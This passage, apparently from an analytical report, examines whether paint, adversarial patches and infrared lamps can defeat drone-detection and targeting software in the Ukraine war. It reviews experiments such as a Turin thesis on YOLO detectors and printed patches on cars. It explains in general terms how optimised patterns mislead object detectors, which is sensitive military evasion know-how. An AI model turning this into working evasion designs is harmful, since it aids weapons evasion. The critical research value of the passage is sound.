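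Fenix Insight's *Infrared dazzlers on Geran OWA-UAVs* describes some crashed Geran-2 and Geran-3 drones with lights similar to the lamp in the photograph. It leaves open whether the lights stay on throughout the flight, or whether an operator or the drone itself switches them on when an attacker approaches.

The boldest claim, which Lenta.ru attributes to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, is that a flash from the lamps throws an interceptor off course and may even damage its sensors. This is hard to believe, because the same report says that Ukrainian interceptors use thermal cameras to look for the heat of the Geran's engine. Lamps of this kind typically emit light with a wavelength of around one micrometre or less, just beyond what the eye can see, while thermal cameras usually record wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. Militarnyi's *Russians Equipped Shahed with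 Infrared Searchlight to Blind Ukrainian Pilots* points out that these cameras do not register the lamps' light.

Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence outlet, thinks the lamps are mainly for use against helicopter pilots, whose night-vision devices do record such light. The pilots would be worth targeting because helicopters sometimes shot down up to 40% of the drones in their areas, according to a September 2025 statement by Ukraine's commander-in-chief. But modern night-vision devices have built-in protection against bright light, and Militarnyi concludes that only combat use can show how well the lamps work.

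Yury Knutov, a Russian historian of air defence, was also doubtful. He told the Russian outlet 360.ru that a lamp might blind gunners who use active infrared sights, which light up the target, but he expected it to be expensive and of little use against passive sensors, which only receive heat. He added that an infrared source is easy to see, and he suspected that the talk of blinding lamps was guesswork. The lamps do exist, but their purpose is disputed and nobody has published a measurement of their effect.

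### The striped trucks

The hardest case to classify is a group of Russian army trucks painted with stark black-and-white stripes. Photographs began to circulate in late May 2026, and the trucks soon became known as "zebras". Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, counted at least two designs on two makes of truck. The paint is meant to hide trucks from drones, rather than drones from a defender's camera. The case is still useful here because it is the best-documented recent attempt to defeat recognition software with paint, and several specialists have explained in public how it might work.

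The paint takes its name, "dazzle", from a scheme that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to make German submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and distance. According to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026), the Admiralty's figures for 1918 were inconclusive. Submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships slightly more often than plain ones (1.47% of sailings against 1.12%), but a smaller share of the dazzle-painted ships they hit sank (43% against 54%).

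The trucks probably face the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Software on the Hornet may flag possible targets, an operator picks one, and the drone then flies into it by itself. Newdick thinks the paint is meant to work during the search, before the software has flagged anything. If it flags nothing, the operator may never look closely at the truck.

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect its performance. For Russian trucks, forest green and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues. Stripes cover such cues and add unfamiliar ones, so the filters that normally respond to a truck respond less, and the confidence score may fall below the threshold. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise said that the paint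 pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", because detectors often rely on a few very specific features.

Militaries may also deliberately limit their detectors to a narrow range of targets. De Cubber noted that software trained to find military buses should not apply that label to school buses. A narrower detector is safer for civilians, but it is probably easier to defeat with unexpected paint.

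None of this makes the stripes an adversarial pattern. No report suggests that anyone computed them against a detector. The Russians seem to have put white paint over the trucks' dark green, perhaps with some black, and the designs differ from truck to truck. This has practical consequences:

- Unfamiliar paint has no guaranteed direction. It may lower a detector's score, leave it alone or even raise it. The designers of an adversarial pattern search specifically for changes that make the detector fail.
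- The painters don't need to know anything about the detector. If no Ukrainian training set contained a striped truck, the paint could affect several different detectors at once, while a computed pattern may work only against detectors similar to the one its designers used.

Detectors can fail badly on out-of-distribution images even when nobody is trying to fool them. The German thermal detector, for example, missed nearly every drone in LRDDv3's thermal images. Researchers therefore have to test a computed pattern against plain or arbitrary paint on the same object to find out whether it does more than any unusual paint job would.

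Russia's tyre-covered bombers probably belong in the same category. Images of aircraft with tyres on their wings appeared in August 2023, and observers guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare a target with a stored picture. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the idea, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top of it. Her statement is stronger evidence than an outside guess, but she gave no numbers. Newdick adds that Russia shaded its warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes for the same purpose.

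### Did the stripes work?

Nobody has published a test of dazzle paint against drones, and opinions differ widely. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military site, argues in a UNIAN report that the paint makes no sense because recognition software works on a completely different principle from the optical rangefinders that naval dazzle was meant to confuse. It is right about the difference, but that doesn't show that the paint is useless. Humphreys's explanation requires only that the trucks look unfamiliar, whatever the painters believed about naval dazzle.

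Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos." He offered no data, and a commander has good reason to sound confident. He may still be right, because a human operator can strike the truck without software recognising it.

A Russian military blogger also doubted that the stripes would affect modern software, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, says in the report that the stripes' effect depends on the sensor. Ukrainian drones reportedly use both ordinary and thermal cameras, and if the thermal camera does most of the detecting, paint offers very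 little protection. However, Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London says the paint itself might reduce the heat a truck gives off, or the Russians might combine it with thermal camouflage.

### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys sees two limits to the paint. The first is that a human operator can easily recognise a striped truck, and the stripes may even help, since they make it far more conspicuous than a green one. The second is that the paint may not work for long, because Ukraine can retrain its software on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the paint, and the cycle starts again. RFE/RL suggested that this might already be happening, based on photographs of a second, swirling design.

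A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, similarly told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but had no comment on the specifics. By July, a Brave1 spokesman was saying in the Economist article carried by Infobae that Ukraine adapted faster. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence for it. Neither side has revealed how long one round of adaptation takes.

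Marijan warned that retraining software too aggressively on one pattern might make it flag things that merely look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. Moore worried that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on a pattern only to see a new one arrive. Newdick, however, pointed out that software could be trained to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The software could then use the stripes to identify a truck as Russian, even if they had hidden it a month earlier.

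The cycle would run differently for drones. A truck has to come in for a new coat of paint, but a Geran flies only once, so the factory can change the paint on the next batch. CSIS measures the pace of changes to the Geran in weeks. But defenders also see many Gerans, and they can use every interceptor's video and every wreck for training. They could also add a new paint scheme to computer-generated images before many real examples exist. It isn't clear which side would have the advantage.

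Distance also limits the effect of paint on drones. A Geran-2 has a wingspan of 2.5 m. Through the 10-degree lens described earlier, it would be about 55 pixels wide at 500 m, enough for a bold pattern to show, but only about 14 pixels wide at 2 km. Through an interceptor's 90-degree lens, it would be only about 24 pixels wide at 100 m. Beyond that distance, the pattern is mostly a blur, and the software has to use the drone's outline or heat.

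### No confirmed computed pattern on a drone

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a drone carrying a computed pattern in the field. The closest is one sentence in the Economist article, which reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle camouflage of their own, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. The article does not name the type of drone, say how many there are, report any effect or suggest that anyone computed the pattern against a detector, so on this evidence the drones belong in the same category as the trucks.

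The absence of a known case is only moderate evidence that nobody has used such a pattern. A lamp or a dummy missile is obvious in a photograph of a wreck, but a computed pattern may look like any other strange paint. An analyst would need to test it against detectors alongside other paint, or find the files used to make it. A military that had such a pattern would also have good reason to keep it secret, because publicity would lead opponents to retrain their detectors sooner.

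A simpler explanation for the silence, though, is that most combat drones still have human pilots, so Russia has had little reason to make a pattern that misleads only software.

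## How an optimised pattern misleads a detector, and the tests on drone images

No one has confirmed a computed pattern on a drone in the field, so the evidence for the second premise, that a pattern can make a detector miss a drone, has to come from mathematics and experiments. The mathematics is simple, and researchers have demonstrated the weakness many times on other objects, but surprisingly few experiments have put the pattern on the drone itself.

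### From spam filters to patches

Attacks of this kind are older than modern image recognition. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one spam filter could learn which innocent words to add to a message to get it past another, according to *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (Quaranta, 2025), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino in Italy.

A decade later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues did something similar to image-recognition software. They changed pictures by amounts too small for a person to see, and the software mislabelled them. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a review of more than 100 studies of physical examples, dates the discovery to 2014 and the first successful test outside the computer to 2017.

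The early attacks slightly changed every pixel in the image, so an attacker would have needed access to the picture after the camera had taken it. Lohn and colleagues point out that someone who has broken that far into a military network can do more destructive things than alter pixels. The adversarial patch, which Tom Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not require that access. It is a printed pattern that the attacker places in the camera's view, and it can be as garish as necessary because it only has to mislead software.

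Brown's patch worked on software that assigns one label to a whole picture. In 2018 and 2019, other researchers extended the idea to detectors, including those that find people in surveillance footage. By 2020, researchers had designed patterns to hide military aircraft from airborne cameras. In nearly all this work, the camera was pointed at people, road signs, vehicles or parked aircraft.

### A toy detector with 100 pixels

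A simple example shows why a computed pattern can mislead a detector more than a random one can. Suppose a very small detector takes 100 pixels as input, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight, +0.1 for half the pixels and -0.1 for the other half, and adds up the results to get its confidence score.

Suppose also that drones tend to be slightly brighter at the pixels with positive weights. A typical drone has a brightness of 0.57 at those pixels and 0.43 at the rest, so its score is:

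50 × 0.1 × 0.57 - 50 × 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.70

With a threshold of 0.50, the detector finds this drone.

Suppose every pixel is then shifted by 0.05 against its weight, so that pixels with positive weights get darker and those with negative weights get brighter. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and 100 shifts lower it by 0.5. The score drops to 0.20 and the detector misses the drone. A person would barely see the difference, because 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

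Random shifts of the same size have little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker, each shift still moves the score by 0.005, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical net change is 0.005 × √100 = 0.05. The score usually stays between 0.60 and 0.80, and the chance that it falls below 0.50 is less than one in 10,000.

Real detectors have millions of weights in many layers, but most of their arithmetic is the same multiplying and adding. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) notes that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to this linear behaviour. In a linear system, many small changes to the input in the right directions add up to a large change in the output.

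In the toy model, a computed pattern's advantage over a random one grows with the number of pixels. With n pixels, computed shifts change the score by n × 0.005 and random shifts typically by √n × 0.005, so the advantage is a factor of √n. Through a 10-degree lens, the 35 cm drone from the earlier example is 38 pixels wide at 100 m and 4 at 1,000 m. If it filled a square of that width, the advantage would fall from a factor of 38 to a factor of 4. The true loss is probably greater, because distance also blurs the pattern.

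### What any repainting does

So far the shifts have been small, but paint can change a surface completely. If all 100 pixels in the toy image become white, the positive and negative weights cancel and the score falls from 0.70 to 0. If each pixel takes a random brightness, the score averages 0 and is typically within about 0.3 of that. Both changes erase the slight brightness differences that the detector was trained to detect, and neither requires knowing the weights.

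A computed pattern could lower the toy detector's score further, but the detector already usually misses a white or randomly patterned drone, so there is little left to gain. Real detectors are harder to mislead because they also respond to the drone's outline and its contrast with the sky, which paint only partly controls. Still, a computed pattern also replaces the drone's familiar surface, so an experiment needs random or plain surfaces for comparison.

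### One pattern for many views

The small shifts in the toy example work for only one image. If the drone moves one pixel to the side, every shift falls on a neighbouring pixel, whose weight may have the opposite sign. If the weights are in no particular order, about half the shifts would raise the score, and the computed pattern would do no better than a random one.

A drone in flight turns, tilts, comes closer and passes through changing light, so designers look for a single pattern that minimises the detector's expected confidence score over many views. This pattern is normally weaker in any one view than a pattern computed for that view alone.

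Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, list this dependence among the weaknesses of attacks on detectors. An attack may work for one type of object, orientation, position or size in the image and fail for another. They studied the problem with footage of military and civilian vehicles 1 to 5 km from the camera, so their targets were again on the ground.

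### White-box attacks and transfer

In the toy example, the attacker has to know which pixels have positive weights. A white-box attack is one designed with full access to the target detector. Such access is realistic if the defender uses a detector that anyone can download, or the attacker captures an interceptor drone with the software on board. Otherwise, the attacker has to design the pattern against a substitute detector and hope that it transfers. Transfer is the degree to which a pattern made against one detector also misleads another.

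Lohn and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the target network. They trained a small network to sort everyday pictures into ten categories, which it did correctly 73% of the time. They then attacked it five times, each time assuming the attacker had different knowledge of the network's design and training images.

| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy |
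|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 65 percentage points |
| The design and the training images | 63 points |
| The training images only | 57 points |
| The design only | 58 points |
| Neither | 55 points |

An attacker with full knowledge of the network reduced its accuracy to 8%, slightly worse than guessing. An attacker with neither the network's design nor its training images still reduced it to 18%. Blurring the attacker's own training images to imitate a different camera weakened the attack by only another 2 percentage points.

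The experiment strongly favoured the attacker, who could adjust every pixel of each picture separately, including the background. Someone who paints a drone controls only its surface and has to choose one pattern before the flight. Lohn and colleagues chose a simple task because it was quick to compute, and they warn that results will vary from case to case. If the experiment's figures did hold for drones, keeping a detector secret would hardly protect it.

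Patterns on objects can transfer much less well. Before designing any of his own, Quaranta took ten patterns from three earlier papers and added them to photographs of drones. They had been designed for purposes such as hiding people from surveillance cameras and evading detection from the air. They had little effect on his drone detectors. Both the detector and the object had changed, so the test doesn't show which mattered more, but it suggests that an attacker could not simply reuse a published pattern.

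### The Turin experiment

Quaranta then designed patterns for drones, and his thesis appears to be the most direct published test of adversarial camouflage on a drone. He trained three versions of the YOLO detector (5, 8 and 10) on about 4,000 images of drones and tested them on 100 others. He computed each pattern with full access to one of the three detectors (a white-box attack), then tried it on all three. He used software to add the patterns to the photographs, so no physical drone carried one.

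Quaranta also tested random noise and plain white as controls. The table shows recall for the unaltered drones, the two controls and one pattern optimised against YOLOv5.

| Surface of the drone | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Plain white | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Random noise | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Pattern optimised against YOLOv5 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

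The optimised pattern cut recall by 0.63 on YOLOv5, the detector it was made against, which went from missing 4 drones in 100 to missing 67. Recall fell by 0.40 and 0.30 on the other two detectors. Precision changed by no more than 0.03 on any detector, so the pattern mainly caused missed drones, with few extra boxes drawn elsewhere.

The transfer to the other two detectors is also substantial, but this was an easy test because all three detectors belong to the same family and Quaranta trained them on the same images. In terms of the RAND experiment, he knew the training data and had a good approximation of the design. A military detector trained on classified footage from a different camera would be harder to mislead, and one from another family might be too. Quaranta suggests testing Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector, to see whether the weakness is specific to YOLO.

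The published figures also contain an error. The thesis lists the same row of results, digit for digit, for this pattern and another one, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is uncertain which pattern produced them. The size of the effect still seems about right, because the other patterns in the series cut recall by 0.40 to 0.62 on the detectors they were made against and by 0.27 to 0.52 on the others.

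### Most of the loss came without optimisation

Random noise cut recall by 0.34, 0.23 and 0.17 on the three detectors, a little over half as much as the optimised pattern did on each. Plain white cut it by 0.27, 0.25 and 0.09. The optimised pattern cut recall by 0.29 more than noise did on YOLOv5, the detector it was designed for, but by only 0.17 and 0.13 more on the other two.

Quaranta concludes that the optimised patterns work more by exploiting weaknesses specific to each model than by simply putting something unusual on the drone. The extra loss on YOLOv5 is large enough to support part of that claim. But in his controls, a surface with no design behind it caused more than half of the total loss, which fits how the toy detector behaves when its familiar surface disappears.

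Three of the patterns made against other detectors reduced YOLOv5's recall more than that of their intended target, which should rarely happen if the patterns worked mainly by exploiting quirks of one detector. YOLOv5's recall also fell the most with noise and with plain white. It seems to have been the detector most sensitive to unfamiliar surfaces, whether or not they were optimised.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe the search for an adversarial example as a search for data that is out of distribution for the model. On that view, a computed pattern is one kind of unfamiliar surface.

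With only 100 images, chance alone gives each recall figure an uncertainty of roughly 4 or 5 percentage points. If the results for noise and the optimised pattern are treated as independent samples, the 13-point gap on YOLOv10 is only about twice the uncertainty of the difference, while the 29-point gap on YOLOv5 is more than four times that uncertainty. The benefit of optimisation is therefore fairly clear on YOLOv5, which the attacker had access to, but less clear on YOLOv10, which the attacker had not seen.

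Adding the surfaces by software may also have exaggerated all the detection losses. A real white drone has shadows beneath its arms and bright edges in sunlight, and a digital overlay can flatten this shading or make it look wrong. White is common among consumer drones, so the training images probably included some white ones, yet plain white made two of the detectors miss a quarter of the drones. The overlay's artificial look may explain part of that loss and, if so, part of the loss from the optimised pattern too.

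### A success rate of 100%

Quaranta's thesis reports an attack success rate of 100%. He tested three of his best patterns and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the drone or gave it a score below a chosen threshold. He repeated the count for thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Threshold | Success rate of the three patterns |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 53% to 66% |
| 0.70 | 73% to 86% |
| 0.85 | 99% |
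| 0.90 and above | 100% |

The success rate has to rise with the confidence threshold, even if the pattern does nothing, because a higher threshold discards more detections of every kind. At a threshold of 1.00, practically every unaltered drone would also count as a successful attack. A higher success rate at high thresholds therefore doesn't by itself support Quaranta's conclusion that the patterns defeat any system that demands high confidence.

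The thesis does not report how often unaltered drones scored below 0.90, so the size of the pattern's effect is unknown. If 60 of 100 unaltered drones did, the pattern would have raised the share of missed drones from 60% to 100%, which is still a serious loss. If 95 did, the pattern would have added only 5 percentage points, and the detector would already have been useless at that threshold. Detectors often give clearly visible objects scores below 0.90, so the baseline could be high.

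A counter-drone system also seems unlikely to use such a threshold, since Laroca and colleagues settled on 0.375 and SCOUT continued tracks with scores as low as 0.06. The figures for 0.50 are therefore much more informative. They are also easier to interpret, because the detectors missed only 4% to 9% of the unaltered drones in the recall test. If that test used a similar threshold, the patterns caused most of the misses at 0.50.

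These figures don't show how many attacks would have succeeded at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.10. Either threshold would recover a drone whose score the pattern had reduced to 0.40, but not one reduced to 0.02. A plot of recall against false alarms for plain, noisy and optimised drones would show the effect of lowering the threshold, but the thesis reports only the share of successful attacks.

### Large drones and a digital video

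The choice of test images also favoured the attacker. Quaranta picked the 100 images by hand and left out very small drones, because a pattern on them would not have been visible enough to give meaningful results. That is reasonable in a study of patterns, but the results apply only to drones that are large and clear in the picture. Quaranta also kept the test images at their original size, which preserved details that a system that shrinks its frames might lose.

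His last experiment used video. Software added a pattern to every frame of a clip of a flying drone, and a YOLOv10 detector received the altered clip as if from a live camera. The detector had followed the drone reliably in the original clip, but in the altered one it lost the drone much of the time and often gave it very low scores when it did find it.

The thesis gives no figures for this test, such as the share of frames with a detection or the longest run of misses. The length of the gaps in detection matters a great deal for a working system. SCOUT, for instance, keeps a track alive for half a second without a valid detection, so a pattern that hid a drone in every other frame might barely affect it, while one that hid the drone for two seconds at a time would repeatedly break the track.

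Software added the pattern to the video, as it had to the photographs. Because it placed the pattern separately in each frame, the pattern shifted slightly on the drone from one frame to the next, which a painted pattern would not do. Video compression added further distortions. It isn't clear whether these faults strengthened or weakened the effect. Quaranta names both as limitations and describes a test on a physical drone as the natural next step.

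### Aircraft seen from above

*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), published in the journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, seems to confirm the Turin result on a larger scale. It tested computed patterns against YOLOv8 and found an average success rate of 78.86%, much higher than for random noise. The average stayed above 65% when patterns designed on one size of YOLOv8 model were tested on other sizes.

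The study used the MAR20 dataset (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which contains 3,842 Google Earth images of 60 military airports, with 22,341 aircraft of 20 military types. The camera looks straight down, and most of the aircraft are presumably parked. The images do not resemble a quadcopter against the sky, even though "low-altitude defence" suggests small drones near airports and cities.

The airport images in MAR20 are also too coarse for anyone to recognise a drone in them. *EarthNets* (2022), a catalogue of satellite and aerial image datasets, lists MAR20's resolution as 1 m per pixel. At that resolution, a 15 m fighter would be about 15 pixels long, while a 35 cm drone would cover about a third of one pixel's width.

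The study still provides evidence that a computed pattern can make YOLOv8 fail on aircraft seen from above, and its comparison with noise shows that optimisation contributed a good deal. This comparison seems more favourable to optimisation than Quaranta's, possibly because the two studies measured different things. The Beijing patterns were designed to cause false detections as well as misses, so a success rate of 78.86% does not necessarily mean that the detector missed nearly four-fifths of the aircraft.

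The transfer result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the different sizes of YOLOv8 share the same basic design. A defender who switches from one size to another is still using a very similar detector.

### The wider literature on drones and patterns

Most other papers that combine "UAV" with "adversarial patch" put the camera on the drone. In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024), a detector on a drone looks for objects on the ground. *ARMOR* (2026) covers car detection in images from a stationary overhead camera, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tests printed patterns on vehicles. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), the drone is the object to be detected, but the attack is on detectors that use radio signals.

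*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists physical patches among the threats to cameras that look for drones, and describes the danger as greatest for small aerial targets against complex backgrounds. That claim about small targets is only partly convincing. Small drones often score just above the detection threshold, so a slight drop in score is enough to make a detector miss them. But a small drone also covers very few pixels, which leaves little room for a pattern. The German thermal detector missed most of the smallest drones even without a pattern on them, so distance and clutter are likely to hide such a drone before a pattern can contribute much.

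Tests with the drone as target are recent, even for ordinary disturbances. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines fog, and notes that the CST Anti-UAV collection contains no sequences filmed in bad weather. The HazyDet collection covers drones and haze, but its camera is on the drone and points at the ground. Researchers have only begun to measure how fog affects this task, so it is not surprising that they have measured so little about adversarial camouflage.

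Secrecy may explain part of the gap, since a military that has tested patterns on drones has little reason to publish the results. Convenience probably explains more. Large collections of street scenes and overhead images have existed for years, and they show cars and aircraft large enough for a pattern to be easily seen. Public collections of drone images contain mostly small targets, so a researcher who wants to test patterns on them must first discard many of the images, as Quaranta did.

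### How far the second premise holds

A pattern on a drone can make a detector miss it, at least in digital images where the drone is large and clear. That detectors are vulnerable to such patterns is beyond serious doubt, because the weakness follows from how these networks calculate and researchers have shown it on many other objects. There is no good reason to think drones are an exception. But the figures for drones rest mainly on one master's thesis with 100 hand-picked images, so they should not be used to predict how many drones would get past a real camera.

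Optimisation matters less than the term "adversarial camouflage" suggests. In Quaranta's test, a pattern optimised on a copy of the detector lowered recall 29 points more than random noise did, but only 13 to 17 points more against detectors that were merely similar. Keeping the detector secret protects it against the strongest attack, but not against unfamiliar surfaces. A defender can prepare for those without knowing anyone's pattern, for example by including more of them in the training images.

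The Turin test also matches only some of the camera's jobs. During a wide-area search, a small drone covers a few pixels and its surface is hardly visible. A pattern has a better chance against a camera that has zoomed in to confirm a radar detection, or against an interceptor near the end of its approach. Through a 90-degree lens, the 35 cm drone is only about 34 pixels wide even at 10 m. An interceptor closing at 20 m per second then has half a second left, and SCOUT's track would last at least that long even if the detector missed the drone.

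## Whether the effect survives on a real object outdoors

The third premise is that a pattern still works on a real drone, against a detector that the pattern's makers have not seen. In the Turin test, software added the patterns to finished photographs, so printing, weather and the camera lens did not alter them. On a real drone, all three change the pattern before it reaches the detector.

### From the printer to the camera

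A pattern first loses colour when it is printed, because ink cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46% less saturated than specified. They then computed one pattern from idealised colours and another from colours the printer could produce, and tested both on simulated aerial images of vehicles. The printable pattern did worse against some recognition models and better against others, so printing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

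Changes in lighting cause more trouble. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh put a printed patch into an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects, then tried to reproduce each change of conditions digitally. Under a coloured lamp, the detector's average precision was 40%, compared with 14% in the closest digital imitation, so the patch was much less effective in the real scene. The printed patch also stopped working when strong light washed out the picture, which did not happen in the digital version.

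Under an overcast sky, a drone's underside receives light only from the ground, which typically reflects about a fifth of the light that falls on it. White paint on the underside is therefore less than 20% as bright as the sky behind it, and black paint is about 1% as bright. A pattern that runs from full black to full white on a screen has less than a fifth of that brightness range on the drone, and a camera that sets its exposure for the sky may record the whole pattern as nearly black.

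Viewing angle matters because one pattern has to work from every view. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this weakens the attack, using a model that labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded. A single pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58% of the same images, and in 42% when it also had to be printable. Over a larger set of images, the printable pattern worked 29% of the time when the camera was almost directly overhead, and never when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

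Movement blurs the picture. With an exposure of 1/500 of a second, a drone crossing the view at 20 m per second travels 4 cm while the shutter is open. Through the 10-degree lens used in earlier examples, this blurs the drone across four or five pixels at 100 m and about one at 500 m. A camera that turns with the drone avoids most of this blur. This is harder for a camera on an interceptor, because the interceptor tilts and turns. If it rotates at 100 degrees per second, the picture through a 90-degree lens blurs by 3 or 4 pixels in the same exposure.

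Video compression then removes more detail. Most video formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so a drone 38 pixels wide has only 19 columns of colour information. These formats also tend to discard faint, fine detail first. An interceptor that runs its detector on board may use the camera's uncompressed images instead.

Blur and compression make plain drones harder to detect too, so a camera test needs a plain drone for comparison.

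### What distance removes and what it leaves

In the earlier example, each pixel covers 4.5 cm at 500 m, so the camera averages out any finer detail on the drone's surface. If the software then shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, each pixel covers about 14 cm, roughly the width of a small quadcopter's body, and little of the pattern remains beyond its average colour.

In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, with the camera nearly overhead, the pattern succeeded in 69% of cases from heights of 19 to 30 m but in only 4% from 50 to 63 m. The 2 m wide pattern spanned about 57 pixels from 25 m up and about 26 from 55 m. A 35 cm drone is 26 pixels wide at about 150 m through the 10-degree lens. The comparison is inexact because the simulation used a decal on a vehicle, not a whole drone against the sky, but it suggests that a pattern on a small drone could lose its effect well before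 500 m.

Averaging the pattern within each pixel still leaves the drone darker than the sky. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 0.8 and the drone's surface averages 0.3. A pixel that falls entirely on the body records 0.3, and one crossed by a 2 cm arm at 500 m records about 0.58. Both values are darker than the sky, and a plain drone with the same average brightness would produce the same values. Changing the drone's average brightness would be ordinary blending, which needs no computed pattern.

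In thermal images, a printed pattern mostly disappears at any distance because most paints and inks give off heat about equally well whatever their colour. Sunlight can, however, warm dark areas more than light ones. A hot motor still shows up as a bright spot against a cold sky.

### Printed patterns on cars

The nearest outdoor evidence concerns cars seen from above, not drones. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* covers three cars, filmed from a building about 40 m high beside a side street and from a drone about 60 m above a car park. The pattern was designed with full access to the detector, an older YOLO model.

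The study measures the effect with the detector's objectness score, which rates how strongly a region looks like an object of any kind. On screen, it compares each car's score before and after software adds the pattern, then averages the relative drop. Outdoors, where exact before-and-after pairs are hard to get, it divides the average score in frames with the printed pattern by the average in frames without it. The table gives both results as the share of the original score that remained, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

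| Arrangement of the pattern | On screen | Side street | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest on screen | 14% | 43% and 75% | No result |
| More robust outdoors | 27% | 20% to 34% | 21% to 75% |

The arrangement that worked better on screen lost much of its effect in the street. The other still worked well there, but its results in the car park varied widely with the car and the light. One likely reason for the reversal is that the first arrangement relied on precise alignment with the car, which small errors and changes of viewpoint disturbed.

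These percentages describe changes in the detector's score, not how often it misses the car. If a pattern cuts a car's score from 0.90 to 34% of that, the car scores 0.31, and a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would still report it.

The outdoor test also had no random or plain pattern for comparison. The on-screen test did include a random pattern, which in the sturdier arrangement cut average precision from 56% to 20%, while the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. The random pattern thus caused nearly three-quarters of the drop that the optimised one did, a larger share than in the Turin test. Some of the outdoor effect may likewise come from putting any large, unfamiliar print on a car.

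Size is another reason for caution, because the largest sheet measured about one square metre. A quadcopter 35 cm wide fits inside a square of about 0.12 square metres, and much of that is empty air between its arms. A Geran is closer in size to a car.

### No successes in 21 pairs

Shrestha and colleagues also ran a physical test, with less encouraging results for an attacker. They put printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each model with and without the pattern, from distances scaled to imitate a camera tens of metres up. In all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the pattern.

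The pattern succeeded in none of the 21 attempts, and the researchers put the upper bound on its true success rate at 13.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − 0.133)²¹, or 5%. Their simulation had predicted a 12.1% success rate for this kind of view. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time, so the test can't show that the pattern worked worse in reality than in simulation.

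The researchers warn against treating the figure as a bound for full-size vehicles outdoors. They took the photographs indoors and on a driveway, always from nearly overhead. They also report one success, in which the score fell from 0.57 to 0.36, at a distance too close to count towards the bound. This fits the finding that patterns generally work better when they fill more of the picture, but it is a single case.

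Their simulation is more informative about detectors than the 21 pairs are. The optimised patterns hid at most 6.8% of vehicles from any of the four detectors tested, including one that the patterns' designers had full access to. For three of the four, an ordinary printed design of the same size hid more than half as many vehicles as the optimised patterns did. The patterns were far more effective against some models that label individual pixels, but that is a different task from drawing boxes around drones.

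Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier field studies, both from 2022, that reached different conclusions. Du and colleagues found that printed patterns on and near cars did transfer to the physical world, while Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real threat to overhead detectors might be lower than earlier research suggested. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites Du's paper alongside its outdoor results, which may be the same measurements, so the two papers can't safely be counted as separate confirmations.

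### A printed object that misled commercial drones

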